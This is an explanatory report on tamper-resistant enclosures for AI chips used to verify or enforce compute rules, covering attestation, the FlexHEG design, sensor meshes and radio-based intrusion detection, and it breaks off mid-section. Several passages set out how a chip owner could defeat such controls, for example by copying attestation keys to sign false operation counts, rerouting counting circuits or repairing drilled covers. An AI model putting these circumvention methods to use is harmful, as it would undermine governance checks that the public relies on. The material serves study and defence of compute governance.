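# Tamper-resistant enclosures for AI hardware that work without external monitoring

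## What is a tamper-resistant enclosure, and why put one around AI chips?

A tamper-resistant enclosure is a sealed housing that makes the electronics inside it slow, difficult or expensive to open, probe or alter. Many also contain sensors that detect tampering attempts and trigger the erasure of any secret keys inside. Banks have long used these enclosures in hardware security modules, which are sealed computers that guard cryptographic keys. More recently, researchers in AI governance have proposed similar housings for the chips that train and run large AI models. If a company or government promised to use its chips only in certain ways, the housings would give others a reason to believe the promise. Some of these proposals require a housing strong enough to enforce the promise even if no inspector, camera or outside computer ever checks on it.

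An AI chip here means an accelerator, a chip built for AI computation, together with its memory and circuit board. Examples include Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs. Training a leading model takes many thousands of these chips, and a handful of companies control their design and manufacture. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) add that a chip is a physical object that sits in one place, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them around the world. This is why there is interest in attaching rules to the hardware. A rule might cap the size of a training run, limit how many chips may work together, or stop a chip from running without a current licence.

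### The owner as attacker

Writing such a rule into a chip is the easier part. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that much of the technology is already on sale. The iPhone's chips block unauthorised applications, and some commercial processors need a licence to unlock their functions. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) applies the idea to accelerators, using security blocks inside the chip to prevent unauthorised use.

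But the party bound by the rule has physical possession of the chip. Engineers developed most chip security to protect users' secrets from thieves and hostile programs. Under a rule on AI computation, as O'Gara and colleagues observe, the user may instead be the attacker. That user can take the chip to a laboratory and work on it for years. Electron microscopes, which can image a chip's circuits, and focused ion beams, which can alter them, are getting cheaper.

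Chipmakers did not design today's chips to resist an owner with a good laboratory. CNAS finds that commercial security features typically offer no defence against a well-resourced attacker with physical access. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) is a security study of Nvidia's confidential computing, the feature that hides data on a GPU from whoever operates the machine. It puts sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe its connections, outside the threat model.

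### What a signed statement rests on

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) uses "Prover" for the party that wants to show it is following a rule and "Verifier" for the party that wants to be convinced. In a treaty between two states, each would be both Prover and Verifier. The Verifier usually cannot watch the Prover's chips while they run, so it needs evidence from the chips that the Prover cannot forge.

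Attestation is the standard way to get them. In the definition given by *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware produces a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch, and the signature traces back to the manufacturer. It works in four steps:

1. Each chip holds a private key, a long secret number that should never leave it. The manufacturer certifies the matching public key, which anyone may see.
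2. When the chip starts, it computes a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
3. It signs the fingerprint with the private key.
4. The Verifier checks the signature against the certified public key, and the fingerprint against that of the program both sides agreed on.

If everything matches, the Verifier concludes that a genuine chip is running the agreed program. This conclusion depends on the private key having stayed where the manufacturer put it. Harack and colleagues treat this key as the crux of the mechanism, and many of the other verification techniques they survey rely on the same condition.

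Suppose a Prover promises to spend no more than 10²⁶ operations on any training run, which was the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order. Each accelerator counts its operations and signs the total once a day, and the Verifier adds up the totals. Now the Prover opens one accelerator and copies its key. From then on, an ordinary laptop can use the key to sign reports of "zero operations" while the chip runs at full speed. The signatures are valid because a signature proves only that the signer had the key, not where the key was. The Verifier can't tell the false reports from the true ones and doesn't know when the key was copied, so it has to doubt every report that arrived after the chip left trusted hands.

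The Prover can get the same result without touching the key. If it reroutes the wire that carries the operation count, the chip will sign a wrong number with a genuine key. An enclosure therefore has to protect both the key and the circuits that supply the data to be signed.

Researchers have already taken keys in this way. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks disclosed in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, on trusted execution environments, the isolated areas of a processor that produce attestations. Both require someone to fit a device inside the machine. With less than $1,000 of equipment, TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from machines that counted as fully up to date. The researchers could then run GPU work outside the protected environment and still pass Nvidia's attestation check. *TEE Anchor* notes that a well-guarded data centre resists such attacks better, since the attacker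 must reach the machine. Because the guards work for the Prover, however, a rule on AI use can't rely on them to stop the Prover from tampering.

A secure enclosure is meant to provide the missing barrier. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes an enclosure that could surround one chip, one circuit board, several accelerators in a server tray, a full rack or something larger. In the paper's design, known as FlexHEG, the enclosure also holds a guarantee processor, a small auditable processor that checks whether the accelerator is following the rule.

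### Degrees of protection

A *tamper-evident* enclosure leaves a trace of interference that a later check can find, such as a broken seal that nobody can replace. A *tamper-resistant* enclosure makes interference slow, difficult or expensive. A *tamper-responsive* enclosure detects interference as it happens and acts at once. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), the action can range from zeroisation, the immediate erasure of secret information, to permanent self-destruction of the chip. The better enclosures combine all three properties.

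Writers use "tamper-proof" more loosely. O'Gara and colleagues use it for measures that make tampering impossible within the means of any relevant attacker, while Harack and colleagues reserve it for theoretical hardware that nobody could modify without destroying it. Yet *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) applies it to the enclosure in its own design. The term is best read as describing an ideal. Petrie and Aarne themselves think that nation-state attackers can probably defeat today's best enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate.

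That cost matters more than whether a break is possible in principle. Petrie and Aarne ask only that getting round the system should cost more than it gains, for most actors in most circumstances. How costly each enclosure must be to break depends on how many a cheat has to open. Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator, peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. At that rate, ten thousand of them would need about 58 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, and they would take longer in practice because real training runs below the peak. To hide such a run, a Prover would have to defeat thousands of enclosures.

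The main threat in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* is a clandestine project with about $1 billion that wants to unlock 10,000 chips or more. Even if it gets the chips for free, it can spend at most $100,000 per chip on average. But much of the expense of an attack is in discovering a method, which the attacker pays for only once. If opening each further enclosure then takes an hour and a few hundred dollars, an attacker who can fund a very expensive first break can unlock the whole fleet. A useful estimate of an enclosure's strength would therefore give both the cost of opening the first one and the cost of opening the thousandth.

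### Covert and overt adversaries

Attackers also differ in how much they mind being caught. Petrie and Aarne distinguish a covert adversary, which cheats only if it expects to escape detection, from an overt one, which is willing to break the rule openly. CNAS adds a milder setting, in which attackers spend little and are very averse to being caught.

Companies under domestic regulation are covert adversaries. Whistleblowers could expose them, so they can involve only a few trusted people, although Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests involved dozens of employees before it was discovered. A state that secretly evades a treaty is also covert, but Petrie and Aarne suppose that it could assign hundreds of specialists to the task. Once a state decides to leave the treaty openly, it has no secret to keep and could assign thousands.

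Evidence of tampering strongly deters covert cheating, even when inspectors check only a small share of devices. If a Prover has secretly opened 1,000 of its 100,000 sealed accelerators, an inspector who examines 300 at random has a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one that was opened (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Even if the inspector overlooks the evidence half the time, the chance of catching the Prover is 78 per cent. The Prover could report a few opened accelerators as lost, but could not plausibly report a thousand. This is why Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for verification, provided that nobody can open a large number of devices unnoticed.

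The same seals are useless against an overt adversary. A government that has announced its withdrawal does not care what an inspector would find, and it will probably not let the inspector in. Only a response that takes effect before the government gets around the rule can stop it. Petrie and Aarne therefore require the enclosure to disable the accelerator permanently before anyone can circumvent the guarantee logic or extract the keys, so the enclosure must react faster than the attacker's tools can work. A government can also become an overt adversary later. It might follow the rule for years while quietly studying a few enclosures, then openly break it with a method ready to use on all the rest.

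### What "without external monitoring" demands

Outside monitoring means any check made from outside the enclosure, such as a visit, a camera, a network tap or a regular status signal. Such checks can have practical drawbacks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the available methods, rates physical inspection as deployable today but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous oversight.

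Without external monitoring, an enclosure has to do more than show that someone tampered with it, because a broken seal deters cheating only if somebody will look at it. CNAS sets out a staged plan that starts with firmware updates that add an early form of operating licence to exported chips. The next step is tamper-evident chips, for cases where occasional inspections are possible. Later generations would have stronger hardware to make inspections less necessary.

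A stand-alone enclosure, one meant to uphold a rule without inspections, cameras or regular contact, can't rely on remote signals either. Harack and colleagues describe one such signal, "liveness pings", in which the hardware answers a cryptographic challenge from the Verifier every few seconds. A chip on an attacker's workbench would miss its challenges, which would alert the Verifier. Even where pings are available, an attacker with a copied key can answer in the chip's place, and accelerators break down so often that a missed answer is poor evidence of tampering.

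The enclosure must then do everything the monitors would have done. It has to sense an intrusion at any time, even when the Prover has cut the power. It has to respond without outside confirmation, which makes a false alarm expensive. It must also contain the rule the accelerator has to follow and all the information needed to judge whether the accelerator is following it. And the protection has to last for the chip's working life, against an owner who can practise on spare units and whose failed attempts will go unreported. The attacks of 2025 show why lasting protection is hard to achieve. According to *TEE Anchor*, fixing the underlying weakness requires a change to the processor's hardware, which a manufacturer cannot make remotely to a chip in a sealed box.

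An enclosure can work without outside checks only once it is sealed. Someone other than the Prover must still make sure that the box was sound when it was closed and that nobody had copied its key. Harack and colleagues suggest mutual verification of the supply chain and installation in front of inspectors.

### Three claims an enclosure might support

People who say that an enclosure "works" may have any of three claims in mind, and the claims call for different hardware.

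One is a claim about the past, that the chip did only what its signed record states. The enclosure has to keep the key and the measuring circuits intact until the record is signed. Zeroisation serves this purpose well because it erases the key when someone opens the enclosure, so a Prover who has done so can no longer sign a record. The Verifier doesn't have to watch continuously, but it does have to ask for the record at some point and treat a missing one as suspicious.

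To support the claim that a chip will never do what the rule forbids, the enclosure must be able to disable the accelerator, not just erase its keys. A chip without its keys can no longer sign, but it can still compute, and an overt adversary has no further use for its signature. A stand-alone enclosure would be most valuable for this claim, because an inspector can report a breach but cannot prevent one.

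The last claim is that the secrets inside have not leaked. These may be the attestation keys or a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up its abilities. When they are weights, the Prover is often the one who needs protection, against spies or a disloyal employee. Hiding a large training run takes thousands of doctored chips, but one opened box may be enough to steal a model, and an inspector who samples 300 machines in 100,000 has a 0.3 per cent chance of finding it. A leak can't be undone, so the enclosure has to erase the secrets before an intruder can read them. Petrie and Aarne would also have each accelerator send a frequent "all OK" signal, so that others stop trusting a machine once an intruder has opened it. An enclosure without outside contact can't send this signal, and the damage can spread beyond the box. In the scheme they propose for encrypting traffic between accelerators,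 an attacker with the keys from one compromised device could read or forge messages from the devices that send data to it.

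## Who has proposed enclosures that need no outside monitoring, and how would they work?

The most ambitious proposal for a stand-alone enclosure is FlexHEG. The idea came from David Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds high-risk research. He and three co-authors developed it in an interim report in August 2024 and in a series that ARIA commissioned, published in April 2025. By the time of the series, they had come to doubt that the first versions of the enclosure could work without inspectors.

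### Fewer inspections, or none at all

The staged plan that CNAS published in January 2024 would put a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would check that the chip has up-to-date firmware and, where the rules require one, a valid operating licence, and would block the chip if either were missing. The plan stops short of a stand-alone enclosure. It aims to make inspections less necessary, but CNAS still wants a way to track who owns each chip, and some inspections where a policy requires them. The plan would also have the US government tie export licences to the security features on each device, so that officials could see how the hardware held up in easier settings before relying on it in China.

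*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a short memo from August 2024, goes further and sets two conditions under which each chip could check its own compliance, with no need for a central chip registry, location tracking or human inspections. First, nobody should have a technically viable way to bypass the check, even by highly sophisticated tampering, without leaving the device permanently inoperable. Second, the people who make the rules should be able to change them without new hardware. The memo presents this as a way to ease strategic concerns, since a state that would never admit foreign inspectors to its data centres might accept a rule that its own chips enforce. This version still needs outside checks at the factory, because the memo leaves the security of the assembly chain to other measures.

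Petrie, Aarne and colleagues give a fuller design in their interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024). They chose a tamper-responsive enclosure over a tamper-evident one for situations in which "conventional inspections or enforcement are not feasible". In their design, the chip never reports to anyone without its owner's permission, so it could run in a data centre with no internet connection. They put the guarantee processor on a separate chip, which outsiders can audit more easily than a block within a secret accelerator design. However, a smuggler could intercept accelerators before anyone attaches the processor, unless the manufacturer pairs the two so that neither works alone.

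### From incoming data to a signed claim

Suppose the rule is that no model may use more than 10²⁶ operations in training. Petrie and Aarne describe a way for the enclosures in a cluster to keep count together. Combined with the rest of the FlexHEG design, it would work like this:

1. Encrypted data arrives from another enclosure. The guarantee processor decrypts it and reads a log attached to the front, which lists how many operations each accelerator has contributed so far.
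2. The guarantee processor adds the operations of its own accelerator and compares the total with the cap.
3. If the total is below the cap, the data goes through and the accelerator does its work. The guarantee processor encrypts the result, attaches the updated log and sends both on.
4. If the work would break the cap, the guarantee processor refuses to let it proceed. The accelerator comes to no harm and can go on with other tasks.
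5. When training ends, the owner can ask for a signed certificate. It might state only that the model used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, without giving the exact number or anything about the method.
6. If someone tries to break in at any point, sensors trigger the erasure of the keys and, in the stricter version, permanently disable the accelerator. The tamper circuit is separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can set it off by remote command.

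The log has to list each accelerator's operations separately to avoid counting the same work twice. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its own result back. If the log held only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, B's log shows that 2,000 of those operations were A's, so A counts them only once and gets the correct total of 3,000. For a million accelerators, the log would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes of data that accelerators normally exchange.

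A cheat could still get around the cap by training a model up to it, exporting the model, and loading it into a "new" run as if it were ordinary training data. Petrie and Aarne suggest two defences. An auditor could inspect incoming data and vouch for it, which brings back an outside party. Alternatively, the enclosure could reject any large file without proof that the file had existed for, say, three months, and a public blockchain could supply this proof. To reach 10²⁷ operations, the cheat would then need ten successive runs and more than two years. This second defence works without an auditor, but it would delay honest users with fresh data. The enclosure could let in small amounts of data freely as long as it kept a tally of them.

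### Treating the accelerator as a black box

None of this works if data can reach the accelerator by another route. Petrie and Aarne therefore favour an interlock, a component that all data and instructions must pass through to reach the accelerator. They also consider placing the guarantee processor off the data path, for example in the module that manages the server. That would be easier to install, but an attacker could more easily feed the processor false readings.

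With an interlock, designers can treat the accelerator as a black box. An accelerator in a very large training run looks, on its own, much like one doing routine work, since both spend most of their time multiplying matrices. The traffic between accelerators shows whether they are working on the same model, and the interlock can read this traffic without its designers knowing how the chip works inside. Nvidia or Google would have to share less about their designs, auditors would have to take less of the chip on trust, and engineers could adapt the interlock to a new type of accelerator more quickly.

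The operation count in step 2 is a weak point because it has to come from inside the black box. Petrie and Aarne assume that the interlock can obtain it, perhaps from the chip's performance counters, its power use or the program code sent to it. But Petrie and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to fully trust what a secret or very complicated chip reports about itself. They write that the guarantee processor could at least rely on the traffic and its own clock.

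The guarantee processor could use elapsed time alone to set an upper limit on how many operations a chip has performed. An H100 can perform at most about 1.7 × 10²⁰ low-precision operations in a day, so the processor could count that many for every day of use. This would disadvantage honest owners, whose chips run well below peak speed and would reach the cap too early. For a more precise check, the guarantee processor could redo a random sample of the accelerator's calculations. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be fast enough to double-check one of the 192 computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, which would take roughly 1/192 of the whole chip's computing power.

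An interlock placed closer to the accelerator can inspect more of its traffic but has to work faster. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes of data a second with its memory, 900 gigabytes with neighbouring accelerators and 128 gigabytes over the connection that leads to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne think the most promising place for an interlock that outsiders could add to existing machines is the network interface controller, the card that links a server to the rest of the data centre. The card already handles the slowest of these three streams, and modern versions include encryption hardware. But traffic between accelerators that share a faster direct link bypasses the card, so the enclosure would have to surround the whole group.

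*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* raises two objections to this architecture. The guarantee processor becomes a single point of failure, and the published literature has not settled how much performance the accelerator would lose if all its traffic had to pass through another chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate the part of that loss due to encryption at about 3 per cent of an H100's computing power if all the direct traffic between accelerators is encrypted, and about 0.5 per cent if only the traffic to the wider network is. They don't give a figure for the added delay, which could matter more in a large training run.

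### Who can change the rules

Rules may be useless within three years, so FlexHEG allows updates after the enclosure is sealed. The guarantee processor holds the public keys of *n* authorised parties and accepts an update only if at least *k* of them have signed it. For example, if the parties were seven governments and the threshold were five, no government could impose an update alone, and any three could block an update. The threshold could be higher for rewriting the whole system than for adjusting a single number. An update could also change which parties are authorised.

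If the owner only wants to prove compliance, updates can be voluntary. Each signed claim states which rules the processor applied, so a Verifier can reject a claim based on an old version. Enforcement is harder, because an owner who dislikes a new rule can decline to install it. The FlexHEG proposal would solve this with an expiring licence. The guarantee processor would regularly need a new licence, for example every three months, stating the oldest version of the rules that is still acceptable. Without one, it would block the accelerator. The licence could arrive by any channel, including a one-way link that lets data in but not out, so no information about the owner's work would have to leave the building.

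This arrangement protects privacy, but it still requires regular contact with an outside party, so an enclosure that depends on it does not fully stand alone. The parties that sign the licences could also idle every chip by withholding them. Petrie and Aarne consider a fallback set of minimal rules that nobody can revoke, under which the chip would always run, though at reduced performance. The interim report suggests a limit on cluster size as one such rule. But if someone later found a security flaw in the fallback, nobody could repair it without the owners' cooperation, and the flaw could remain for the life of the enclosure.

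### Which uses need a tamper response

Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence enough for claims about the past. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* lists many such claims, such as how much computation went into a model, what data it was trained on or how it scored on a safety test. Owners could also prove that no forbidden training run took place in a data centre, if signed records account for the centre's full capacity and none of the recorded work belongs to such a run.

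Four uses need a tamper response: caps on training runs, operating licences, protection of model weights, and binding commitments (rules that owners adopt voluntarily and cannot lift for a set period).

The version of FlexHEG closest to being built relies on outside monitoring. An enclosure that works without it has to be tamper-responsive, but the first project in Petrie and Aarne's research plan is a tamper-evident enclosure. It would adapt existing seals, locks and cameras and could be in use within one to three years. They treat an enclosure that could withstand an openly hostile state as a possible separate project, and suggest that governments with classified knowledge of hardware security might be better placed to judge whether it is feasible.

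### Why the inspectors came back

Dalrymple originally envisioned devices that would need no outside monitoring. As *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes the idea, each device would automatically enforce a public set of rules, with no software bugs and no possibility of physical tampering. No authority would need to know who owned a device or where it was. While writing the 2025 series, the authors concluded that key parts of this vision were probably infeasible, at least at first, for both technical and political reasons.

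One reason is that a chip cannot observe everything a rule might be about. A program that searches for flaws in computer systems runs the same way whether its user means to fix the flaws or exploit them. Someone outside the enclosure would need some information about the user to tell which.

The authors also decided that the original vision required too much trust. The rule-checking software, the update process and the enclosure would all have to be essentially flawless, and nobody could justify believing that before the technology had been widely used. They therefore call occasional physical inspections "likely a practical necessity" for early versions. Inspectors would need to know where the hardware is, so inspections also bring back the registry of owners and locations that the authors had hoped to abolish in the 2024 memo. In August 2024 they called it unclear whether a nation-state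 could break the best existing enclosures, but by April 2025 Petrie and Aarne thought one probably could.

The original vision also depended on a permanent ban on any update that would make chips report on their owners. Enforcing it would require a precise definition of "reporting home" or "backdoor" in firmware that nobody could ever change, and the authors doubt that anyone could get that definition right the first time. They now think the best way to preserve the spirit of the original is to use FlexHEG only for verification, perhaps with voluntary binding commitments, and never to force updates on owners.

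These arguments don't all count equally against a stand-alone enclosure. The first, that a chip cannot detect malicious intent, does not apply to a simple cap on operations, because a chip can count them. The argument from trust applies to any rule, but it is weaker for a design that has survived years of public attack than for a new one. A simple, fixed rule on mature hardware therefore remains possible in principle, though it is much more limited than the flexible system in the 2024 memo.

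Other writers assume that monitoring will continue. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the right standard is the kind of tamper-evident assurance that nuclear inspectors provide. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that seven call for on-site inspectors and four include on-chip verification mechanisms. In the system that Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient, every chip sits in a monitored facility with cameras, network and power sensors and, at first, inspectors with constant physical access. On-chip mechanisms would make this cheaper and let permitted work continue. As a last resort, the operator could cut the power to the building.

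### How far the work has got

Little hardware has been built so far. Alongside the interim report, developers were building a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, mostly for the AI processor. It was a starting point for other researchers and did not aim to meet all the security requirements. Petrie and Aarne also mention a prototype that monitors a chip by measuring its power use in fine detail. The 2024 memo had predicted that a concerted effort could produce compelling prototypes by the end of 2025.

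In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still placed FlexHEG's verifiable claims in the category "requires R&D", along with on-chip counting of operations and hardware off-switches. This category covers technically plausible ideas that lack working prototypes, at levels 2 and 3 on the technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 (a basic concept) to 9 (a system proven in use). Physical inspection is in the top category, at levels 7 to 9. The ratings are based on published work and use the more cautious assessment where sources disagree, so they may not reflect progress inside companies. One company, TamperSec, is developing physical tamper protection for AI hardware.

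Estimates of how long the rest will take vary widely, partly because they have different end points:

| Source | What would be ready | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Adequate hardware security from leading chip firms | 18 months to 4 years |
| Petrie and Aarne | A tamper-evident enclosure for existing data centres | 1 to 3 years |
| Petrie and Aarne | FlexHEG through added parts or new firmware, if integration is easy | 2 to 4 years |
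| Petrie and Aarne | FlexHEG built into the chips used for frontier AI | 3.7 to 7.9 years |
| *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* | On-chip mechanisms in sufficiently wide use | 5.5 to 8 years |

The estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years is the sum of two periods. Petrie and Aarne guess that adding the new hardware to all leading accelerator designs would take 1 to 4 years. Older chips without it would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, a range they take from data by the research group Epoch AI.

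The second period depends on how fast the world's stock of chips grows. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips was rising about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, the chips in place when a new generation goes on sale would make up about 10 per cent of the total computing power after 2.7 years and 4 per cent after 3.9. If growth slowed, the older chips would matter for longer.

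The development time counts only from when a manufacturer begins serious work, so one that began at the end of 2026 would finish between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne had wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, because companies were planning enormous data centres for 2025 to 2030 and the hardware in them might still be running well after that. Integrated hardware can no longer meet this target. Added parts or new firmware could have met it only if work had started as soon as the paper appeared in April 2025, run into few problems and finished at the fast end of the range.

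Retrofitting also has security drawbacks. An added component may be easier for an attacker to separate from the accelerator than one on the same piece of silicon, and the supply chain needs extra protection because somebody has to attach the component after manufacture. Firmware is even quicker than retrofitting, but it depends on the chip's existing physical security.

Money is also a constraint, since Petrie and Aarne estimate that a major independent effort would cost $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for its four projects add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, with only 2 to 10 for the tamper-evident enclosure. Most of the work would go into the guarantee processor and the software that describes and checks what the accelerators are doing.

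In an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington, Nora Ammann and Dalrymple argue for a public programme of about $30 million over three years. It could follow the model of DARPA, the US defence research agency, with several teams competing on different approaches, or be run by a single non-profit set up for the purpose. The goal would be a prototype at readiness level 5 or 6, shown to work in a realistic setting, which industry would then turn into a product. They also argue for developing the design in the open, so that outside experts can test it and come to trust it.

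Ammann and Dalrymple think companies are unlikely to build the technology on their own. But Petrie and Aarne expect companies to develop one part of it, tamper resistance, anyway to protect their model weights, so they give it a lower priority in their plan. However, a company protecting its own weights may reasonably want a way to open the enclosure for repairs, and FlexHEG could not safely allow its owner to do that.

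## How does an enclosure detect that someone is breaking in?

An enclosure detects a break-in by measuring its own physical properties, such as the resistance of a wire or how radio waves travel through the case. It compares each reading with a reference taken when the enclosure was intact, and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. Designers decide separately what the alarm should trigger.

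Readings also change for harmless reasons, because circuits are noisy, materials expand as they warm up, fans vibrate and parts age. A lower alarm threshold catches smaller intrusions but causes more false alarms. Petrie and Aarne want false alarms to be rare enough not to disrupt AI developers, which is a demanding standard for a large fleet. Suppose 100,000 enclosures each take four readings a second, or about 1.3 × 10¹³ readings a year in total. If every false alarm destroyed the accelerator inside, and the owner would tolerate losing 1 per cent of the accelerators a year, at most one reading in about 13 billion could cause a false alarm.

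### Conductive meshes

The simplest sensor is a switch that trips when someone lifts the lid. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2022) reports that Amazon's hardware security module for cloud keys has one. A lid switch doesn't detect a hole drilled elsewhere, so stronger modules surround the electronics with a mesh of fine conductive tracks. A monitoring circuit sends a current through the mesh. A drill that cuts a track stops the current, and partial damage changes the resistance.

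The width of the tracks determines the smallest hole that is certain to cut one. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (2019), give two rules of thumb. When tracks of width *w* overlap across several layers and leave no gaps, the mesh reliably detects a drill 2*w* wide. When there are visible gaps as wide as the tracks, the drill must be 3*w* wide. They know of no commercial mesh fine enough to reliably detect a drill smaller than 0.3 mm, the size implied by a payment-industry test requirement.

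Many products use a coarser pattern of tracks. The envelope around IBM's 4765 module has four layers of tracks, at most 0.3 mm apart on the most sensitive layer. The layout differs from one device to the next, and opaque resin hides it. HP's Atalla module has a single loop whose tracks and gaps are 1 mm wide. The loop sits inside two covers pressed tightly together. Prying the covers apart relieves the pressure and opens several electrical contacts.

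A cut track changes the current immediately, so the delay in detecting it depends on how often the circuit checks it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this kind of active sensing reacts on the order of milliseconds. False alarms are most likely during shipping, when heat, cold and vibration can exceed the device's normal operating range.

Measuring a mesh's electrical resistance detects only changes in the mesh's own tracks. Immler and colleagues therefore consider this kind of mesh easier to bypass than one checked by measuring capacitance, especially if the device has been switched off.

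### A cover that contains its own key

Capacitance is how much charge two conductors store for a given voltage between them. It depends on how much the conductors overlap, how far apart they are and what lies between and around them. A capacitance sensor can therefore detect damage to nearby layers as well as a broken track.

Immler and colleagues built such a sensor from ordinary flexible circuit board. Their cover is 140 mm square and 0.24 mm thick. Inside, 16 transmitting electrodes cross 16 receiving electrodes between two grounded copper shields, forming 256 sensor nodes with about 1,800 crossings each. The tracks and gaps are 0.1 mm wide, so by the 3*w* rule the mesh reliably detects a 0.3 mm drill. Thinner drills might escape detection, but they are usually too short to reach the circuit board it protects, which lies 7.4 mm below the cover's surface. A drill is usually no more than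 15 times as long as it is wide, so even a 0.3 mm drill reaches only about 4.5 mm.

The cover also acts as a physically unclonable function (PUF), because manufacturing never produces exactly the same tracks twice. Each node has a capacitance of about 50 picofarads (trillionths of a farad), and neighbouring nodes differ by less than 0.132 picofarads. To measure this small difference, the circuit sends equal and opposite signals into two neighbouring transmitting electrodes. If both have the same capacitance with a receiving electrode, their currents cancel there. Otherwise, a current *I* = 2π*f* *V* Δ*C* remains, where *f* is the signal's frequency (33.3 kHz), *V* its voltage and Δ*C* the difference in capacitance. Eight pairs of transmitting electrodes and 16 receiving electrodes give 128 such differences.

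The device turns them into a key each time it starts:

1. It checks every electrode for breaks and short circuits.
2. It measures all 128 differences ten times and averages the results. This takes 384 milliseconds and reduces the noise by about 70 per cent.
3. It subtracts the average of each group of 16 values. A change in temperature shifts a whole group together, so this step removes most of its effect.
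4. It assigns each value to one of 40 intervals of equal width, and each interval has its own symbol. At the factory, the device stored each value's distance from the middle of its interval. It now subtracts that distance, so that a little noise is unlikely to push the value into the next interval.
5. An error-correcting code repairs the few symbols that still come out wrong.
6. The device derives the key from the corrected symbols and uses it to decrypt and authenticate its stored data. If the cover has changed too much, the key is wrong and the data stay unreadable.

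The width of the intervals in step 4 sets the balance between false alarms and missed attacks. It has to allow for noise and temperature drift, so the team calculated it as 2 × 3.29σ + 2*d*. In the circuit's units, the noise σ is 39 and the remaining drift *d* is at most 130 between −20 °C and 60 °C. This gives a width of 517, and the team used about 500.

At a factor of 3.29, noise alone produces a wrong symbol about once in a thousand readings. About 12 per cent of start-ups would therefore have at least one error among the 128 symbols (1 − 0.999¹²⁸), so the design needs error correction. Immler and colleagues left the choice of error-correcting code to later work, so they did not measure how often the complete system would fail to rebuild its key.

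### What happened when researchers drilled it

The team measured 115 covers to find out how much they varied, then drilled several of them. A 0.3 mm hole cuts at least one transmitting and one receiving electrode. The transmitting electrode affects 16 values and the receiving electrode affects 8, with one in common, so at least 23 of the 128 values change. A single hole changed 47 values on one cover and 127 on another.

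Someone who could read all the undamaged values would still have to guess the rest. The difficulty depends on how unpredictable each value is, which the team put at 3.46 bits by a cautious measure called min-entropy:

| Damage to the cover | Values changed | Bits left to guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mm hole, no repair | At least 23 | About 80 |
| 5 mm hole, repaired | 18 | About 62 |
| 0.3 mm hole, repaired | 8 | About 28 |

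Twenty-eight bits correspond to fewer than 300 million possibilities, which a computer can search quickly, so the PUF alone is not enough to protect against a skilled repair. The error-correcting code also has little margin. Temperature changes typically disturbed fewer than three to five values, so the code has to tolerate about that many errors but fail at eight.

A separate check on total capacitance partly makes up for this weakness. It raises an alarm if any node differs from the average by more than 15 per cent, and it would have detected both repaired holes. The larger hole was also easier to repair than it would be in a real attack, because the researchers reconnected some of the electrodes before they mounted the cover. They also had to switch off the check for broken tracks to study unrepaired holes.

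X-ray imaging was also tested as a way to read the key without touching the cover. The X-rays passed through the copper shield and showed the mesh in two and three dimensions, but the images gave no useful information about the capacitances. A better scanner might show more.

While the device is running, it scans the cover in about 38 milliseconds by skipping the extra averaging. It raises an alarm if a value moves too far from its start-up reading or changes too quickly between scans. A tool advancing at 10 mm a second would travel about 0.4 mm during one scan.

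There is less evidence about false alarms. The team tested three covers across the temperature range and put covers through repeated cycles of heat and humidity. Most values returned close to the original afterward. The team did not test a finished enclosure over months of use. A cover of this size also protects only a small circuit board. A server measuring 45 × 76 × 9 cm has enough outer surface for about 46 such covers, and each one could raise a false alarm.

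### Radio waves inside the case

Staat and colleagues tried to find a way to protect a whole server with a few antennas. One antenna sends a radio signal through the closed metal case and another receives it, along with its many echoes from the walls and components. A needle, an extra chip or an open lid changes the echoes. The received signal depends on the objects in the case in such a complex way that the researchers think an intruder could not practically calculate how to cancel the change.

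Their main system measured the signal's amplitude at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 GHz. For each frequency, it compared the new amplitude *a* with the reference amplitude *b* using (*a* − *b*)² / (*a*² + *b*²), which is zero if the two are equal and approaches one if they are very different. It then averaged these values to get a score. If the amplitude rose by 10 per cent at every frequency, the score would be about 0.0045.

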